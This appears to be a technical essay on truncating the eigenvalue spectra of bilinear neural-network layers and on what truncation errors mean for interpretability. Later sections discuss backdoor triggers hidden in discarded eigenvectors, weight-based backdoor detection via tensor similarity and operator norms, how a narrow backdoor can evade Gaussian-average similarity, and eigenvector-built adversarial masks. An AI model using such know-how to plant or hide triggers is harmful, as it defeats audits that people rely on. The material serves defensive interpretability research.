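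The remaining step is from neuron sizes to eigenvalues. An inequality due to Rotfel'd implies that the sum of |λ|^(2/3) for a sum of matrices is at most the total of those sums for the separate matrices. A single neuron has eigenvalues of s(q + 1)/2 and s(q − 1)/2, where q is the cosine similarity of l and r. The sum of their magnitudes to the power 2/3 is s^(2/3) if l and r are parallel and 1.26 s^(2/3) if they are perpendicular. So Σᵢ |λᵢ|^(2/3) is at most 1.26 Σₕ sₕ^(2/3). In the other direction, a layer with one neuron per eigenvector, where l and r are parallel, has Σₕ sₕ^(2/3) = Σᵢ |λᵢ|^(2/3). The lowest penalty for a given Q therefore lies between 79% and 100% of

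3β Σᵢ |λᵢ|^(2/3).

The reduction of up to 21% comes from using one neuron to produce two eigenvalues of opposite sign. For the two outliers of the not-good feature, 0.62 and −0.66, the reduction is close to 21%, since one neuron of size 1.28 can produce both.

This penalty favours concentrated spectra more strongly than the nuclear norm does. One eigenvalue of 1 and four eigenvalues of 0.25 have the same nuclear norm, but the sum of |λ|^(2/3) is 1 for the first and 1.59 for the second. The difference in how it treats small and large eigenvalues is also greater. For squared units with trained output weights and the loss ½‖Q − M‖_F², every target eigenvalue below some threshold t becomes zero, while one just above t shrinks only to t/2 and larger ones hardly change. The table sets both thresholds to 0.45.

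| Target eigenvalue | 5 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output weights (nuclear norm) | 4.55 | −2.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained output weights (2/3 power) | 4.92 | −2.90 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent may not find these best solutions. When all of a neuron's weights are close to zero, its output is a product of three small numbers, while its penalty is a sum of squares. If the weights are small enough, the penalty always outweighs the output's effect on the loss, so a neuron that has shrunk to nearly zero can't grow back, even if the layer would benefit from it.

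With many outputs, the penalty acts on neurons rather than on each output's spectrum. The output weight c becomes a column of D, and the same calculation applies with the column's length in place of |c|. *Rank regularization and Bayesian inference for tensor completion and extrapolation* derives this form for general three-way arrays.

In that 2013 paper, squared penalties on the three sets of factors are equivalent to a 2/3-power penalty on the sizes of the components, which for a bilinear layer are its neurons. The penalty can therefore remove whole neurons. But it depends on D only through the length of each column, so for a given length, the penalty on a neuron is the same whether it feeds one output or all 512. If 2,048 neurons remain, every output can still have 512 non-zero eigenvalues.

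### What theory predicts for the spectrum

Erba and colleagues use the nuclear-norm penalty to calculate the spectra of trained networks in a simplified teacher-student setting. A fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, and a "student" network learns from the labels. Both networks consist of squared units with positive output weights. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors with d entries, the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance Δ, and the number of examples n is proportional to d². The student has at least d neurons and minimises the squared error plus weight decay.

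Let S be the teacher's interaction matrix, in units where its squared eigenvalues average about one. In the limit of large d, the student's spectrum is that of

S + δZ − τI,

with all negative eigenvalues set to zero. Z is a random symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries, δ is the noise level and τ is the threshold that weight decay creates. Two equations determine δ and τ from the data, the label noise and the strength of the weight decay. Rearranging the formula for the test error gives δ = dE/(2√n), where E is the root-mean-square error in predicting a new noisy label. With four times as many examples and the same prediction error, δ halves.

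By Wigner's semicircle law, the eigenvalues of δZ fill the interval from −2δ to 2δ, with a density in the shape of a half-ellipse. These eigenvalues form the bulk. A teacher eigenvalue s stands apart from it only if s exceeds δ, as Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, use in their analysis. It then appears in the student as an outlier at

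s + δ²/s − τ.

Smaller teacher eigenvalues disappear into the bulk, whose upper edge is at 2δ − τ. The table shows the results of these formulas for a teacher whose eigenvalues are 5, 3, 0.8 and many zeros.

| Noise level δ | Threshold τ | Outliers | Upper edge of the bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.2, 3.33 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.2, 2.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2, 1.33 | no bulk |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.05, 3.08, 1.11 | 1 |
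| 0.5 | 1 | 4.05, 2.08, 0.11 | no bulk |

Once τ reaches 2δ, only outliers remain, and a truncation that keeps them is exact on every input. Defilippis and colleagues find that for a wide range of dataset sizes with noisy labels, the weight decay that gives the best predictions is just strong enough to remove the bulk, so the best-tuned model can be truncated without error.

The number of outliers depends on the teacher. Defilippis and colleagues study teachers whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−γ). With weak weight decay, the student has about (4n/(Δd))^(1/(2γ)) outliers. For d = 512, γ = 1 and Δ = 1, that is about 88 outliers for n = 1 million examples and 177 for n = 4 million. More data shrinks the bulk but increases the number of eigenvectors worth keeping. With enough data, the student's spectrum approaches the teacher's power law.

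The bulk is most prominent when weight decay is weak and the student can only just fit every noisy label. Erba and colleagues place this point between n = d²/4 and n = d²/2, depending on the teacher and the label noise. At this point, the student's spectrum is mostly learned noise. With very strong weight decay and few examples, all the eigenvalues are zero, so the student learns nothing.

In *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to students with fewer than d neurons. A student with p neurons keeps at most the p largest eigenvalues, so a narrow network behaves as if it were truncated during training. Girardin and colleagues also find that when weight decay is too weak to remove the bulk, keeping only the top (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) or so eigenvalues after training makes the test error fall with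 n at the best possible rate. Truncation can thus improve predictions, because the bulk it discards is noise. This could explain why the loss of Dooms and colleagues' SVHN model dipped during truncation. But the truncated student is then closer to the teacher than to the trained student. The bulk is part of the trained student's output, so discarding it counts in full towards the worst-case error.

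Large eigenvalues can dominate even without weight decay. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) analyse gradient training without it and find that the student learns the teacher's directions one after another, strongest first. While a direction is still weak in the student, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its teacher eigenvalue s, so the time needed to learn it is proportional to 1/s. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, doubling the training time doubles the number of directions learned, and stopping early leaves out the weakest ones.

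Simulations match the predictions closely. Erba and colleagues compare spectra at d = 400, and Defilippis and colleagues go up to d = 800. Erba and colleagues prove their result for n proportional to d², but Defilippis and colleagues assume the same equations hold for other dataset sizes, and Girardin and colleagues rely on a method from statistical physics that nobody has made rigorous for narrow students.

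All this work assumes Gaussian inputs, a single hidden layer, one output and a quadratic teacher. The output weights are fixed and mostly positive, though Erba and colleagues extend their analysis to fixed weights of both signs, for which soft thresholding acts on positive and negative eigenvalues alike. None of it covers trained output weights with the 2/3-power penalty, or hundreds of outputs that share neurons. The activations inside a language model are also far from Gaussian, and a layer in the middle of the model has no teacher with a known spectrum. The theory supports the picture of outliers above a bulk, but it can't predict the eigenvalues of a particular layer.

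### A power law and a semicircle

The two kinds of tail in this theory affect truncation very differently. One is a power law, such as λᵢ = 1/i with 512 eigenvalues. Keeping ten eigenvectors then gives a worst-case error of 1/11 ≈ 0.09 on inputs of length one. The Frobenius norm of the residual is 0.31, and the discarded mass is 3.9, about 43 times the worst-case error. The effective rank is 28, but nine eigenvectors are enough to reduce the worst-case error to a tenth of the largest output.

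If λᵢ = i^(−γ), the error relative to the largest output is (k + 1)^(−γ), so the number of eigenvectors needed for a given accuracy depends strongly on γ.

| γ | Eigenvectors for a 10% error | Eigenvectors for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 21 | 464 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 21 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

Now suppose that the outliers are gone and the remaining eigenvalues follow a semicircle from −R to R. The worst-case error is R. To reduce it to aR, a truncation has to keep every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds aR in magnitude, which is a share of

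1 − (2/π)(a√(1 − a²) + arcsin a).

Halving the error requires 39% of the remaining eigenvectors.

| Error, relative to R | Share of the bulk to keep | Out of 502 eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7% | 19 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 196 |
| 0.25 | 69% | 344 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 438 |

For R = 0.1 and 502 eigenvalues, the Frobenius norm is 1.12 and the mass is 21.3. The effective rank of the bulk is about 360, or 72% of its size.

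A trained spectrum can combine the two. Suppose the target has eigenvalues 1/i and the noise level is 0.05, with output weights of both signs and no weight decay. The first 19 target eigenvalues exceed 0.05 and appear as outliers. Keeping only those 19 eigenvectors leaves an error of about 0.1, the edge of the bulk, whereas without noise it would leave 0.05. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.05 takes roughly 190 more eigenvectors. A threshold of 0.1 from weight decay would remove the bulk, so truncating to 19 eigenvectors would be exact.

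### Why a layer might need a flat spectrum

So far the bulk has been noise, which better training could remove. The opposing argument is that a language model's layers store many facts in few dimensions, which spreads the weights over many eigenvectors.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, construct bilinear layers that store facts. Each fact links a key vector k, such as a representation of "France", to a value vector v, such as one for "Paris". The layer stores a fact correctly if its output for the key is more closely aligned with the right value than with any other. L and R are random, and D adds up one term per fact. For an input z, the output is approximately

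Σₜ vₜ(kₜ·z)².

Take the value of fact i as the output direction, and let all keys and values have length one. The interaction matrix is then approximately

Q = kᵢkᵢᵀ + Σₜ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·vₜ) kₜkₜᵀ.

The first term is the signal. It has one eigenvector, the key of fact i, with eigenvalue 1. The rest is cross-talk from the other facts. Each contributes a small square with a random sign, because random values in 512 dimensions have inner products of around ±0.04. With F facts and random keys, the cross-talk has a nearly semicircular spectrum with its edge at 2√F/d. For 10,000 facts and d = 512, the edge is at 0.39, so truncating to the key alone gives a worst-case error of almost 40% of the signal.

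This estimate is optimistic, because reproducing the formula exactly for all possible keys takes 131,328 neurons. A layer with m random neurons only approximates it, which adds more noise. By a similar calculation, the edge of the bulk is at about √(2(F + d)/m). With 2,048 neurons and 10,000 facts, the edge is at 3.2, more than three times the signal. The key is no longer an outlier, so truncating to the top few eigenvectors would keep noise and lose the fact.

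The layer can still recall most facts correctly, because the cross-talk on the key itself is typically only √(F/(md)) ≈ 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. The large noise eigenvalues matter only for inputs along their own eigenvectors, and no stored key is close to any of these. By the same estimate, the key stops being an outlier at a few thousand facts, which is comparable to the number of neurons. But Garcia and colleagues prove that the number of facts a layer can store grows almost in proportion to its number of weights, and a layer has far more weights than neurons. A layer near its capacity would therefore have no visible outliers for individual facts.

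Trained layers needn't resemble this random construction, and Garcia and colleagues find that they store more facts with the same number of weights. A counting argument applies to trained layers too. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, storing F arbitrary facts takes a number of weights at least proportional to F log V, where V is the number of possible values. Two eigenvectors for each of 512 outputs contain 17% as many numbers as the layer has weights. If facts filled the full capacity of the weights, a description of that size and precision could hold at most about 17% of the facts. This limit applies to the layer as a whole, so a few outputs could still have short spectra if others had long ones.

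Weight decay doesn't guarantee that the eigenvalues will decay, because it removes an eigenvector only if this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the training loss. It usually removes learned noise once there is enough data, but it keeps a bulk that holds facts as long as fitting the training data requires them.

 

The two explanations predict different effects from stronger weight decay. If the bulk is noise, weight decay should shrink it with little loss of accuracy, as Pearce and colleagues observed in image classifiers. If the bulk stores facts, stronger weight decay should make a language model forget some of them, starting with those that are rare in the training text. The weight-decay experiments covered only image models, which have ten classes to distinguish and few facts to store.

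## How far is the worst case from the typical error?

On random inputs of a fixed length, the typical error is usually far below the worst case, and the gap tends to widen as the number of dimensions grows. If a layer has 512 inputs and the discarded eigenvalues sum to zero, the worst-case error is at least 16 times the root-mean-square error. Real inputs can be closer to the worst case than random ones, and an attacker can search for an input that causes it.

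### The average over a sphere

Let x be a random vector of length one, with all directions equally likely, and write R for the residual matrix. The error is xᵀRx = Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ = (vᵢ·x)² is the weight on eigenvector i. All d weights have the same mean and they add up to one, so each has mean 1/d. The mean error is therefore

tr(R)/d,

where the trace tr(R) is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, signs included.

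The mean square also needs the averages of wᵢ² and wᵢwⱼ, which we can call a and b. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees in the plane of vᵢ and vⱼ cannot change any average, so a is also the mean of ((vᵢ·x + vⱼ·x)/√2)⁴. Multiplying this out gives (2a + 6b)/4, because the odd terms average to zero, and so a = 3b. The square of the sum of all the weights is one, which means that da + d(d − 1)b = 1. Together these give b = 1/(d(d + 2)), and the mean square of the error is

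(3Σλᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ λᵢλⱼ)/(d(d + 2)) = (2‖R‖_F² + tr(R)²)/(d(d + 2)).

For inputs of length r, the root of this expression grows by a factor of r², just as the worst case does.

In the six-eigenvalue example that keeps 5 and −3, the discarded eigenvalues sum to 0.2 and their squares sum to 0.54. The mean squared error is (1.08 + 0.04)/48 ≈ 0.023, so the root-mean-square error is 0.15, compared with a worst case of 0.5.

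The typical error is smaller than the worst-case error, but the typical output is also smaller than the largest output, so the approximation isn't necessarily better on typical inputs. In the example, the root-mean-square output is 1.24, so the typical error is 12% of the typical output, while the worst-case error is 10% of the largest output. The gap between these percentages can be much larger. By the rough estimate given earlier, the discarded eigenvalues account for four fifths of the squared Frobenius norm for the not-good feature of the TinyStories model. With RMSNorm inputs in random directions, the typical error is then about 2.6, or 90% of the typical output, and the worst-case error is about 83, or a quarter of the largest output.

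### Signs and dimension

The trace makes the signs of the discarded eigenvalues important. In the table, d = 512 and the worst-case error is always 0.1.

| Discarded eigenvalues | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Worst case divided by root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 502 of 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 1.02 |
| 251 of 0.1 and 251 of −0.1 | 0 | 0.0062 | 16 |
| One of 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 296 |

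In the first row, almost every random input has nearly the same error. Adding the constant tr(R)/d to the description removes most of this error, leaving a root-mean-square error of 0.0009. In the second row, a random input has about as much weight on the positive eigenvectors as on the negative ones, so their contributions to the error nearly cancel. In the third row, a random input rarely has much weight on the one direction that matters.

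When the trace is zero, the worst case is at least √((d + 2)/2) times the root mean square, because the Frobenius norm is at most √d |λₖ₊₁|. This factor is about 16 for d = 512 and 45 for d = 4,096.

Large errors on random inputs are also extremely rare. Garcia and colleagues use a standard tail bound for Gaussian quadratic forms in their proofs. For a standard Gaussian input, whose mean squared length is d, the chance that the error exceeds

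tr(R) + 2‖R‖_F √s + 2‖R‖s

is at most e^(−s), where ‖R‖ is the operator norm. The trace sets the centre, the Frobenius norm the spread, and the operator norm matters only for the rarest inputs. For the second row of the table, setting s = 14 shows that fewer than one input in a million has an error above 20. The worst case at squared length 512 is 51, and the chance of exceeding it is below 10⁻³⁰. Random sampling would never find that input, but an eigendecomposition finds it directly.

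### When the inputs are real data

Real inputs favour some directions over others. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the data. The mean error becomes

tr(RC) = Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ vᵢᵀCvᵢ,

so each discarded eigenvalue counts in proportion to the data's average squared projection onto its eigenvector. A small eigenvalue along a direction that the data uses heavily can therefore matter more than a large one along a direction that it barely uses.

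Suppose the output is 5x₁² + 0.5x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Ordinary truncation to one eigenvector discards 0.5x₂², which has a root mean square of 0.87. Keeping the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue instead discards 5x₁², which has a root mean square of 0.087. This makes the typical error ten times smaller, but it makes the worst-case error on inputs of length one ten times larger, 5 instead of 0.5.

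To do this in general, write x = C^½z, so that the average of zzᵀ is the identity. Then

xᵀQx = zᵀ(C^½QC^½)z,

and we truncate the matrix in brackets before multiplying by C^(−½) on both sides to return to the original coordinates. (Folding RMSNorm's gains into Q used the same step.) If the data is Gaussian with mean zero and the description may include a constant, no other choice of k squares has a smaller mean-square error. The reason is that zᵀMz has variance 2‖M‖_F² for any symmetric M, and truncation minimises the Frobenius norm. For other data the mean-square error depends on averages of products of four input entries, so it is simplest to measure it on a sample.

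Data-weighted truncation drops any direction in which the data has no component, however large the eigenvalue there. The worst-case error is the operator norm of the difference between Q and the truncated approximation, which anyone using this method should compute separately.

For the not-good feature, the estimated spectrum implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the true output and its two-eigenvector truncation on random directions. Pearce and colleagues measured 0.66 on text. The comparison is loose because they used the SAE's activation, which is often set to zero, rather than the raw output, but the gap is consistent with text putting more weight on the two outliers than random inputs do.

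### Small singular values in ordinary transformers

Small components are not necessarily noise in ordinary transformers. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a matrix with independent random entries. Several matrices had some singular values above the range the law predicts and others below it. The singular vectors at both ends tended to line up with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs, while those in between hardly did.

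*Small Singular Values Matter* tests whether this matters by removing a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix of one type. In Pythia's MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle of the spectrum. When BERT was fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. The paper's final version adds that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

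One of their explanations doesn't apply to bilinear layers. The singular values of a rectangular random matrix all start well above zero, so a small one after training can mean that the model has learned to weaken that direction. An interaction matrix is square, and its eigenvalues cluster around zero before training, so an eigenvalue near zero isn't evidence of learning. The other finding, that the data can line up with small components, could well apply to both kinds of matrix.

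*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) shows that a seemingly small truncation error can have a large effect. Xu trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and truncated the change that training had made to each weight matrix. Keeping 50 singular values per matrix preserved about 88% of the squared Frobenius norm, but accuracy stayed at chance. This is less surprising given that losing 12% of the squared norm is a relative error of 35%, and that the truncation affected all of the transformer's internal matrices together.

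Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the matrix that turns a language model's final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. In ten models, changes along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. This is because these directions carry much of the difference between the leading candidates. If "cup" and "glass" are equally likely, a small shift from one score to the other changes the prediction, while the same shift between two implausible words changes almost nothing. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

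When a bilinear layer's output feeds the scores directly, the output direction u can be chosen to match the words being compared. If u is the direction that raises "cup" and lowers "glass", the eigenvalue bound for u limits the error that could reverse their order, whereas the length of the whole error vector counts every word equally.

### Large weights that do nothing on real text

Large weights can also be useless on real text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They expanded it into about 331 million "virtual weights", each giving the direct effect of one token, position or learned feature on another unit. These weights all pass through only 256 dimensions, so they can't be set independently. Some are large only as a side effect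 of training others that share the same dimensions. Turner and colleagues call such a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Each weight has two scores. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities on real text, and its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when it is removed. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" pushes the prediction towards "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. But it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token, because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it.

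Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Pruning by magnitude did much worse. But about half of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness, so the model is far from sparse even without its interference weights.

Turner and colleagues didn't study a bilinear layer, but interactions between SAE features in a bilinear layer pass through a similar bottleneck, so interference could account for part of the bulk. If so, data-weighted truncation would discard that interference with little increase in typical error. But a connection that never matters on real text can still affect the worst case. An input outside the training distribution could activate "IN" without the contributions that normally cancel "utions", and a guarantee for every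 input has to cover that case.

### A trigger in the discarded part

Unwanted behaviour can be concentrated in the small components. *Shortcuts in the Tail* reports experiments on three language models that had learned to rely on misleading cues during fine-tuning. Truncating the smallest singular values of the fine-tuning update reduced this reliance on all four benchmarks, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. An explanation based only on the update's largest components would have missed much of this reliance.

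Testing offers limited protection against worst-case errors. If 10,000 test images produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate on images from the same source is below about 0.03%. The test does not limit the failure rate on images that someone has altered.

The eigenvalue bound also covers altered images. On inputs of length up to r, a hidden trigger that works entirely through the discarded eigenvectors can move the output at most r²|λₖ₊₁| away from the truncated description, whatever the trigger looks like. The output can change by up to twice that amount between a clean input and a triggered one, because the clean input may already have an error of the opposite sign.

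For a small trigger we can do better. Adding t to an input x changes the discarded part of the output by 2xᵀRt + tᵀRt, which is at most

(2‖x‖‖t‖ + ‖t‖²)|λₖ₊₁|.

A 4 × 4 pixel patch can change an image by a vector of length at most 4. For an MNIST image of length 9.4, the limit is therefore about 91|λₖ₊₁|, or 4.6 if the largest discarded eigenvalue of the matrix that acts on pixels is 0.05. Whether 4.6 is small enough depends on the margin between the class scores.

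### Measuring a backdoor from the weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested a different weight-based measure, called tensor similarity, on the house-number classifier with the black-diamond trigger. Tensor similarity is a cosine similarity between two functions. It averages the inner product of the two networks' outputs over standard Gaussian inputs, then divides by the size of each network under the same average. For a single bilinear output without biases, with interaction matrices A and B, the average has a closed form:

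2tr(AB) + tr(A)tr(B).

Setting both matrices equal to R gives 2‖R‖_F² + tr(R)², the numerator of the mean-square error on the sphere. The measure can be computed without data. For a single layer, it equals one only if the two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor.

In the experiment, 10% of the training images carried the trigger and the label 9. The trained model labelled 96% of triggered images as 9 and classified 81% of clean test images correctly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then compared checkpoints from before and after the backdoor training. Their separation score is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups, so a higher score means a clearer split.

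| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all classes | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, class 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The last row requires knowing the trigger in advance. Without that knowledge, tensor similarity separated the checkpoints best, and looking at class 9 alone separated them more clearly. Some of the separation may come from the additional training, but the high score for the attacked class suggests that the backdoor accounts for much of it. Tensor similarity needs a clean checkpoint for comparison, which someone who receives only the finished model doesn't have.

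How well a Gaussian average stands in for real data depends on the data. In a toy task, finding the second-largest of four numbers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the outputs on nine input distributions. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of them but fell to 0.61 when one of the four numbers was always −10, because many weights then had no influence on the answer.

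### What an average can miss

Tensor similarity detected the diamond, but any average over Gaussian inputs can miss a sufficiently narrow mechanism. Take an interaction matrix A with 512 eigenvalues, half of them 1 and half −1. Add a backdoor 3(t·x)², where t is a direction of length one in which the clean output happens to be zero. The size of A under the Gaussian average is √(2 × 512) = √1,024, and that of the backdoor is √(3 × 9) = √27. Since the inner product of the two is zero, the similarity between the clean and the altered output is

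√(1,024/1,051) ≈ 0.987.

On an input along t, the altered output is three times the largest value that the clean output can reach on any input of that length. If nine other outputs of the same size stay unchanged, the similarity over the whole layer is still 0.999, so the change could easily be mistaken for the effect of a little more training.

The operator norm of the difference between the two matrices is 3, compared with 1 for A, so it reveals the backdoor. This norm gives the trigger's strength, and the corresponding eigenvector, t, gives its direction. Adding dimensions with eigenvalues of ±1 brings the similarity closer to 1 but leaves both operator norms unchanged.

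The operator norm can be large because of an input that no image or text could produce. It also measures only the strongest direction, so a change spread over hundreds of eigenvectors can have a small operator norm and still alter typical outputs. For a single output, computing both measures from the clean and altered interaction matrices takes little compute.

### Attacks built from the eigenvectors

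Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to build adversarial masks against their own MNIST classifiers. These masks are patterns that make the model misread a digit when added to its image. They built the masks without any training and without running the model.

The obvious mask for making the model see a 3 is a leading eigenvector for that digit. But eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so this mask would raise other scores as well. Pearce and colleagues therefore took the top ten positive eigenvectors and used the pseudo-inverse to find, for each one, a mask m whose projection is one onto that eigenvector and zero onto the other nine. Adding α copies of m to an image changes the chosen term from λ(v·x)² to

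λ(v·x + α)²,

and leaves the other nine terms alone. The pseudo-inverse gives the shortest mask with these projections. It doesn't control the remaining eigenvectors, including the negative ones, so the effect on the final scores isn't fully predictable from the ten.

The masks worked even though the model was trained with input noise, which should make it harder to attack. On average, masks made from the top three eigenvectors lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels randomly shuffled, and they more often made the model output the targeted digit. The masks don't look like digits, although the eigenvectors used to make them do.

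A second attack exploited overfitting. In a model trained without noise, the leading eigenvectors had patterns at the outer edge of the image, where pixels are active in fewer than 1% of the samples. Pearce and colleagues restricted the mask to those pixels and could again steer the predictions. Testing on clean images would hardly reveal this flaw because those pixels are rarely active in them, but a plot of the eigenvectors shows it.

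Both attacks work through leading eigenvectors, so a truncated description that keeps these eigenvectors can predict much of the attacks' effect. The description would miss an attack that avoids the kept eigenvectors, and only the eigenvalue bound limits the effect of such an attack. The spectrum for the digit 5 showed that this bound can be weak even with six eigenvectors kept.

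## Is a small error enough to make the description faithful?

A small error is not enough, because the eigenvalue bound only limits how far the truncated description's outputs can differ from the layer's. Even when this worst-case error is small, the description may consist of parts that the network doesn't use or that nobody can interpret.

### Many lists of parts, one function

Even zero error does not determine the components of the description. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, we can write it as WWᵀ, and the output is the sum of the squared dot products of x with the columns of W. For any orthogonal matrix O, the columns of WO give the same output, because (WO)(WO)ᵀ = WWᵀ. The eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, are one of infinitely many choices, distinguished by being at right angles to each other.

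Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply criteria from the philosophy of science to interpretability. They cite a case in which two research teams gave contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which looked valid. Among other things, they require an explanation to refer to real entities inside the model and to trace a causal chain from them to the behaviour. Eigenvectors partly meet this requirement, because they come from the weights and removing one changes the output by an amount that we can calculate exactly. The same is true of every column of WO, so this requirement doesn't distinguish between the lists.

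A short description can also reproduce a model's behaviour without separating its mechanisms. In Yongzhong Xu's modular-arithmetic transformers, five directions taken from the path of the weights during training recovered 93–99% of the full accuracy on three tasks. Removing any one of the first three directions ruined performance on all three tasks. But removing ten other directions, chosen for one task, lowered that task's accuracy by 10 to 35 percentage points and hardly affected the other two, which shows that the tasks use nearly separate circuits.

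Measuring whether a person can understand the parts is harder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of parts in an explanation from the number of bits needed to write it down. Ten eigenvectors are only ten parts, but in a layer of width 512 each one is a list of 512 numbers. Writing down twelve eigenvectors per output takes more numbers than writing down the layer's weights.

### When eigenvectors are well defined

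If all the eigenvalues differ, Q determines each eigenvector up to its sign. If two are equal, as happens in modular addition, Q determines only the plane their eigenvectors span, and any two perpendicular directions in that plane can serve as the eigenvectors.

Close eigenvalues cause a milder form of the same problem, because a small change in the weights can turn their eigenvectors a long way. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits the turn. Suppose that Q becomes Q + E, and let v be an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue λ. If v′ⱼ and λ′ⱼ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues after the change, then multiplying (Q + E)v = λv + Ev by v′ⱼ gives

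(λ′ⱼ − λ)(v′ⱼ·v) = v′ⱼᵀEv.

Set aside the new eigenvector that corresponds to v, and suppose that all the other new eigenvalues are at least δ away from λ. Squaring both sides and adding them up over these other eigenvectors gives δ² sin²θ ≤ ‖Ev‖², where θ is the angle through which v has turned. Therefore

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ.

This form requires the eigenvalues after the change. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) gives a bound that needs only the original eigenvalues. The bound is 2‖E‖/g, where g is the distance from λ to its nearest neighbour in the original spectrum. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue moves by more than ‖E‖, so δ is at least g/2 whenever ‖E‖ is at most g/2. For larger changes, the bound exceeds one and holds trivially.

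In two dimensions we can calculate the turn exactly. Let Q be diagonal with entries λ₁ and λ₂, and let E have zeros on its diagonal and ε in the other two places. Then

tan 2θ = 2ε/(λ₁ − λ₂).

The table uses ε = 0.002. The first pair of eigenvalues belongs to the not-good feature of the TinyStories model, and the next two pairs belong to the digit 5. Each pair is treated as if there were no other eigenvalues.

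| Eigenvalues | Gap | Actual turn | Limit from 2‖E‖/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and −0.66 | 1.28 | 0.09° | 0.18° |
| 0.14 and 0.11 | 0.03 | 3.8° | 7.7° |
| 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.01 | 10.9° | 23.6° |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0 | 45° | none |

In every row, the output changes by at most 0.002 on inputs of length one. The angle in the last row would still be 45 degrees if ε were a million times smaller.

The error bound is stable whatever the gaps between eigenvalues, since |λₖ₊₁| changes by at most ‖E‖. The space spanned by all k kept eigenvectors is sensitive to close eigenvalues only when they are on opposite sides of the cut. The theorem also covers whole subspaces, and here the relevant gap is at least |λₖ| − |λₖ₊₁|, the drop in magnitude at the cut.

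*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) interprets the gap as signal strength and ‖E‖ as noise. By the earlier rough estimate, the outlier at 0.62 lies about 0.46 above the bulk, so a change in the weights with ‖E‖ = 0.02 can turn its eigenvector by at most 5 degrees. The 510 bulk eigenvalues are only about 0.0006 apart on average, so a change thirty times smaller can thoroughly mix neighbouring eigenvectors. It therefore makes sense to interpret the outlier's eigenvector on its own, but hardly any of the bulk eigenvectors.

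The theorem's bound allows for the most damaging change of a given size, and random changes usually do less. For example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 per entry, in 512 dimensions, has an operator norm of about 0.0045. For a gap of 0.01, the bound is then 65 degrees, but the noise typically turns the two neighbouring eigenvectors towards each other by only about 0.6 degrees. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) proves a sharper bound for changes that are uncorrelated with the original matrix.

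Retraining a model from a new random start makes a large change to its weights. The close similarity of the top digit eigenvectors across training runs is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem can't explain.

### Features that aren't at right angles

Stable eigenvectors can still be the wrong parts. Eigenvectors are perpendicular, but nothing forces a network to learn perpendicular features.

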